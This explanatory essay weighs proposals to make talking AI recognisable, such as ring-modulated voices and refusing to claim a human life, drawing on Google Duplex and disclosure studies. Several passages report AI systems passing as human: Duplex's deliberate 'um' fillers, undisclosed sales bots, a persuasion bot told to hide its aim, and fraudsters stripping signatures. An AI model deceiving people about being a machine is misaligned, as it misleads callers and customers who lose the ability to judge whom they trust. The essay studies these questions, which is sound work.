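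Security expert Bruce Schneier and computer scientist Barath Raghavan make the most specific proposal. In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025), they want every talking AI to use a ring modulator, the device that gave the Daleks in *Doctor Who* their voices. They argue that labels won't work because AI speech comes in too many forms, and that a listener should be able to recognise a machine from a second of sound, in any language.

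### How a ring modulator changes a voice

A ring modulator multiplies the sound of a voice by a steady tone. Schneier and Raghavan suggest a tone of 30 to 80 hertz (cycles per second) and a strength of at least 20%. One way to mix the result with the original voice is:

output = (1 − m) × voice + m × voice × sin(2πft)

Here f is the frequency of the tone, t is the time in seconds and m is the strength. Suppose f is 30 Hz, m is 0.25 and the voice contains a note of 200 Hz. Multiplying two tones produces tones at the difference and the sum of their frequencies. The output therefore contains the original note at 75% of its former strength, plus new notes at 170 Hz and 230 Hz, each at 12.5%.

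The same thing happens to the voice's overtones, which human vocal cords produce at roughly whole multiples of the basic pitch (400 Hz, 600 Hz and so on). The extra notes fall between these overtones, which makes the voice sound rough and metallic but leaves the words intelligible.

Schneier and Raghavan expect people to learn quickly that this sound marks a machine, because films and television have used it for robots for decades. That is plausible, but their essay includes sample recordings without a listening test. Some people might mistake a weak version of the effect for a bad phone line.

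Software can also undo the effect. The formula multiplies the voice by 1 − m + m × sin(2πft). At a strength (m) of 25%, this factor moves between 0.5 and 1 and never reaches zero, so a program that works out its timing can divide by it and recover the original voice. A company that buys speech from a voice provider could remove the effect before the caller hears it.

### Google Duplex

In 2018 Google chose to have Duplex, its system for making bookings by phone, disclose that it was a machine rather than behave recognisably like one. That May, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of Duplex calling a hair salon and a restaurant. The people who answered apparently did not know they were talking to a machine.

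Two Google engineers, Leviathan and Matias (2018), explained in *Google Duplex* that Duplex said "um" and "uh" to signal naturally that it was still processing. In Google's user studies, these sounds also made conversations seem more familiar. Duplex delayed some replies too, for example after a complicated sentence, because an instant answer would have felt less natural.

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called Google's Duplex demonstration "horrifying" and said the added sounds were meant to deceive the person on the other end. Within days, Google promised a version with "disclosure built-in", according to Meyer's *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off* (2018).

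By late June, Duplex was opening calls with lines such as "I'm Google's automated booking service, so I'll record the call." *Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout* (Nakashima, 2018) describes one call in which Duplex's next word after the announcement was "Um". Google had accepted Walsh's call for an announcement but rejected the part of his proposal about design.

Google had a practical reason for making Duplex sound natural. Scott Huffman, an engineering head at the company, said that people hung up on an early version and that the success rate rose with each step towards a more natural sound. In Scientific American's *How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along*, he says that a plain digital voice led to hang-ups and unfinished bookings.

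This is weaker evidence against a robotic voice than it seems. The prototype that Huffman played to reporters also left an awkward silence and then filled it with an odd "Hello". People may have hung up because of this clumsiness rather than because of the voice. A ring modulator would change how a fluent system sounds without affecting its timing or wording.

Google's solution also fails if the person who answers hands the phone to a colleague, who then hears a natural voice and no notice that the caller is a machine. A robotic voice would still identify the machine.

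### Does it help to know?

Knowing that a partner is a machine may give little protection against persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Participants' support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. A third group also saw the bot's instructions, which included persuading them and hiding that aim, and their support rose by only 6.3 points.

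The label may have failed because people already knew they were talking to a machine. In all three groups, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. So the experiment can't show how a label affects someone who would otherwise take the machine for a person. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, however, cite another study in which dialogue was about as persuasive whether people believed their partner was an AI or a human.

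The quality of a policy argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Who is speaking matters more when the value of the relationship depends on it, as with a friend, a lover or a relative asking for money. Customers also seem to care, since telling them that a caller is a bot can sharply reduce sales.

The 98% to 99% figure also weakens the premise that people need help recognising machines. An ordinary chatbot's polished, informative style may already reveal what it is. However, every partner in the experiment was a machine, so nobody could mistake a person for one. People need more help recognising machines that follow a persona prompt, which judges often take for human, and perhaps machine voices as they improve.

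### What a missing signature would suggest

A behavioural signature protects people only from machines that have it, and anyone who intends to deceive can remove it or run an open model without one. If the public learns that machines sound robotic, people may trust a caller with a natural voice more than they did before, even if the caller is a machine.

Research on labels gives some reason to expect this. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), putting warnings on some items makes the others more credible, even after researchers explain how the labelling works. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) raises the concern that AI labels may lead people to trust false text without a label because they assume a person wrote it. These findings concern posts and articles, and the effect on trust in a live conversation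 partner could be larger or smaller.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 partners, 900 are people, 90 are ordinary commercial machines and 10 are machines set up to deceive. If the commercial machines have no behavioural signature, people judge their partners as accurately as participants did in the study of undisclosed AI teammates. If the commercial machines do have one, people recognise all of them but become half as likely to suspect any other partner of being a machine.

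| Partners | Number | Judged to be machines, without a signature | Judged to be machines, with a signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial machines | 90 | 29 | 90 |
| Deceptive machines | 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| People | 900 | 248 | 124 |

With the signature, people recognise about 61 more commercial machines and mistake 124 fewer humans for machines, but they fail to suspect 1.6 more deceptive machines. That is nearly 40 more commercial machines recognised for each additional deceptive one missed. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Someone who trusts a fraudulent bot could lose their savings, while failing to recognise a booking bot does most people little harm.

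The drop in false accusations matters because people distrust one another when they can't tell who is human. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes the "Replicant Effect", in which people distrust AI-written text in places where they believe machines and people both supply content. Honest people there can come under suspicion too, and would benefit if most machines were easy to recognise.

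Schneier and Raghavan don't expect scammers to use a ring modulator, but they argue that most AI speech will come from major companies' popular voice services, so making it the default there would still cover most of the AI speech people hear. They give no figures. The argument is reasonable if the aim is to let people recognise the machines they meet most often, but it is a poor answer to worries about fraud.

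A default signature could also stop some careless or half-hearted deception. A small firm that wants its sales bot to pass for a person may not bother to remove a signature that its voice supplier adds to every call. The supplier could also forbid removal in its contracts and close the accounts of firms that break the rule, although it would need a way to detect them.

Competition makes it hard for one developer to act alone. If Google's booking system sounded robotic and a rival's did not, and Huffman is right about hang-ups, the rival would complete more bookings. Developers would therefore need a common standard or a law to keep a signature that loses them business.

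### The cost of being recognised

Most of the evidence on the drawbacks of keeping machines recognisable comes from experiments with notices that disclose the machine. The best known, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. When customers didn't know they were talking to a bot, the bots sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Disclosing the bot at the start of the call reduced the purchase rate by more than 79.7%.

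Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019) reports that the company sold financial services, and that some customers learned about the bot only after the conversation or after buying. Late disclosure reduced the loss of sales, but it is useless to someone deciding whether to buy.

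Bots that disclosed they were machines made about a fifth as many sales as bots that did not. Disclosure therefore costs the company money, but the fall in sales also supports the premise that people have an interest in knowing when they are talking to a machine. The customers put off by disclosure may have been prejudiced against a competent machine, as Luo and colleagues suggest, but they were spending their own money and evidently thought the information relevant.

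A loss of cooperation is harder to dismiss because it can leave both sides worse off. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other in any one round, but both do better if both cooperate. Each participant played with either a person or a bot, and the researchers told half of them the truth about their partner and lied to the other half.

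Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% of rounds with people, but telling them they were playing with a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which removed the bots' advantage. The researchers then told another 190 participants that people did better when they treated the bot as human, but this made essentially no difference.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues considered whether people might accept deception in return for better results. Asking people to let a machine pass as human would reveal that it is a machine, so they would have to agree to a general policy in advance. The researchers compare this with orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen to prevent bias. But the jury at such an audition knows about the screen and its purpose. In Nature Middle East (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt responds that people should by default have a right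 to know they are dealing with a machine in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could harm them.

Later studies suggest that the negative effect of disclosure varies a great deal. The label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment had no meaningful effect on persuasion or on how warmly participants felt towards the bot. However, participants had to chat for at least two rounds, so the experiment could not measure how many people would have refused to talk. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues combined 943 results from 327 studies in *Automated Versus Human Agents* (2025) and concluded that customers may be sceptical of automated agents but value their performance. Luo and colleagues also found a smaller negative effect among customers with experience of AI, so it may have shrunk since 2019.

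### The cost of sounding like a machine

Keeping a machine recognisable by its behaviour could have drawbacks of its own, even when the machine has already said what it is. The best evidence comes from a Chinese freight platform that uses a voice bot to offer jobs to truck drivers. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to different versions of the call. Some versions began by saying that the caller was an AI, some added fillers and interjections such as "um" and "well", and one did both.

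The figures below, from the study's *Online Appendix*, are changes in percentage points compared with a plain call that did not disclose the bot.

| Version of the call | Driver responded | Driver showed interest in the job |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Fillers and interjections | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Disclosure, fillers and interjections | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

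Among calls that disclosed the bot, those with humanlike speech did better by about 13 points on response and 14 on interest. This is the nearest available estimate of what a company loses by making an openly identified machine sound less human. It is only an indirect estimate for a ring modulator, because the plain version had no fillers but didn't use a deliberately robotic voice.

UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design* presents the results as evidence that a company can disclose its bot and lose little. But the appendix shows that, with the same humanlike speech, disclosure still lowered the response rate by about 5.5 points.

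Drivers may have preferred a friendlier machine. But the fillers could also have made some of them miss or doubt the notice, especially since the bot then introduced itself as "the dispatcher". If so, the humanlike voice improved results partly by making the disclosure less effective, and the case for a signature would be stronger.

Human likeness isn't always an advantage. In *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026), participants imagined asking an AI representative for help with tasks such as an online order, and small talk about the flu season backfired. Human likeness may also encourage misplaced trust. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), an experiment with 2,165 people, participants rated a system's information as more accurate when it came with a voice as well as text. Ratings also rose when the system called itself "I" instead of "the system", but only in one context. A less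 human manner could therefore lose a company some goodwill but make its users more careful.

### People with synthetic voices, and machines that should seem human

Some people who can't speak type their words and have a computer say them aloud. If voice companies ran all synthetic speech through a ring modulator, these people would sound like machines whenever they made a call, and some of the people they called would probably hang up.

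The closest evidence on how people mistaken for machines might be treated comes from a bargaining game. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people play in groups of three, where at least two players had to agree on how to split 12 points. Every player was human, but the screen presented some of them to the others as AI. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned an average of £0.725 a round, about 18% less than the £0.879 the others earned. They received lower opening offers and were less often part of the final deal, but most of the gap came from worse terms when they were included.

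The gap was almost the same when the instructions described the AI as acting on behalf of a human (£0.148) as when they described it as independent (£0.160). So explaining that a synthetic voice speaks for a person may not be enough to prevent worse treatment. But a label in an anonymous game is very different from a phone call, where someone can explain a disability and talk about their own life.

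Developers could exempt speech aids from the signature, but they would then have to keep offering an unmarked voice, which impostors would try to obtain. Restricting that voice to dedicated devices or verified users would help, but would make disabled people prove something that other callers don't have to. Leviathan and Matias raise the related case of hearing-impaired people who use Duplex to make calls for them. These users need the machine to complete the call, so they lose out when a business hangs up on it.

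In other uses, the machine is meant to seem human. A medical student practising how to break bad news needs a simulated patient who sounds frightened, and a metallic voice would spoil the exercise. The student already knows the patient is a machine, so a notice before the session protects them as well as a metallic voice would. Walsh makes a similar concession for interactive fiction.

He also gives an example he calls more controversial, robots that might make better carers and companions for the elderly if they seemed human. This case differs from the student's because someone with dementia may forget an earlier notice or never understand it. A signature present throughout the conversation could be more useful to that person than to almost anyone else, though it might make the companion less comforting.

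### Comparing possible signatures

No experiment has compared different signatures, so the ratings here are judgements based on the evidence about cues, prompts and voices.

| Signature | Would people recognise it? | Burden on users | Resistance to removal | Risk of catching humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay before each reply | Poorly | High, because everyone has to wait | Low, because extra random delays hide the pattern | High, because people are often slow |
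| Robotic voice | Probably well | Moderate, and higher in long conversations | Low, because software can undo it | Low for most people, but high for users of speech aids |
| Distinctive writing style | Well in long texts, poorly in short messages | Low | Low, because one instruction can change it | Moderate, and higher if people copy the style |
| Refusal to claim a human life | Well, once the conversation turns personal | Low, except in fiction and training | Moderate if developers train it into the model | Low, if the machine explains why |

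A fixed delay is the worst of the four signatures, because people in text chats tend to take slow replies as a sign that they are talking to a person. Instant answers to long questions would be a better signature, since they keep nobody waiting and few people could match them, but an operator can remove it by adding a delay.

A robotic voice has the advantage that few people sound that way. A merely polished voice would not work as a signature. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, listeners often suspected voices that seemed too smooth or too crisp, and most of them labelled five of the eight human recordings as AI. But one reader of Schneier and Raghavan's essay complained that ring-modulated voices are "grating", and someone who talks to an assistant for an hour a day might well agree. Ring modulation therefore suits short calls from strangers better than long conversations with an assistant the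 user chose to open.

A writing style can last as a signature of machines only if people have a reason not to copy it. Hardly anyone would refer to themselves as "the system", for example, whereas anyone can start using em dashes. Unlike most stylistic habits, the phrase would be recognisable even in a short message. An operator could still remove it with a prompt or replace it automatically.

A machine that never pretends to have a human life would not invent a childhood, a spouse or a sore back. If someone asked where it grew up, it would say that it is an AI and didn't grow up anywhere. Changing the subject would not be enough to show that it is a machine, because plenty of people avoid personal questions.

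This rule would reveal machines even to people who never think to ask what they are talking to, because personal questions come up in ordinary small talk. It would also obstruct romance fraud, because the fraudster needs the machine to have a life story. The other three signatures don't withhold anything a deceiver needs. However, the fraudster could switch to an open model that will invent a life story, and a company's persona prompt might override the rule unless developers trained the model to keep it.
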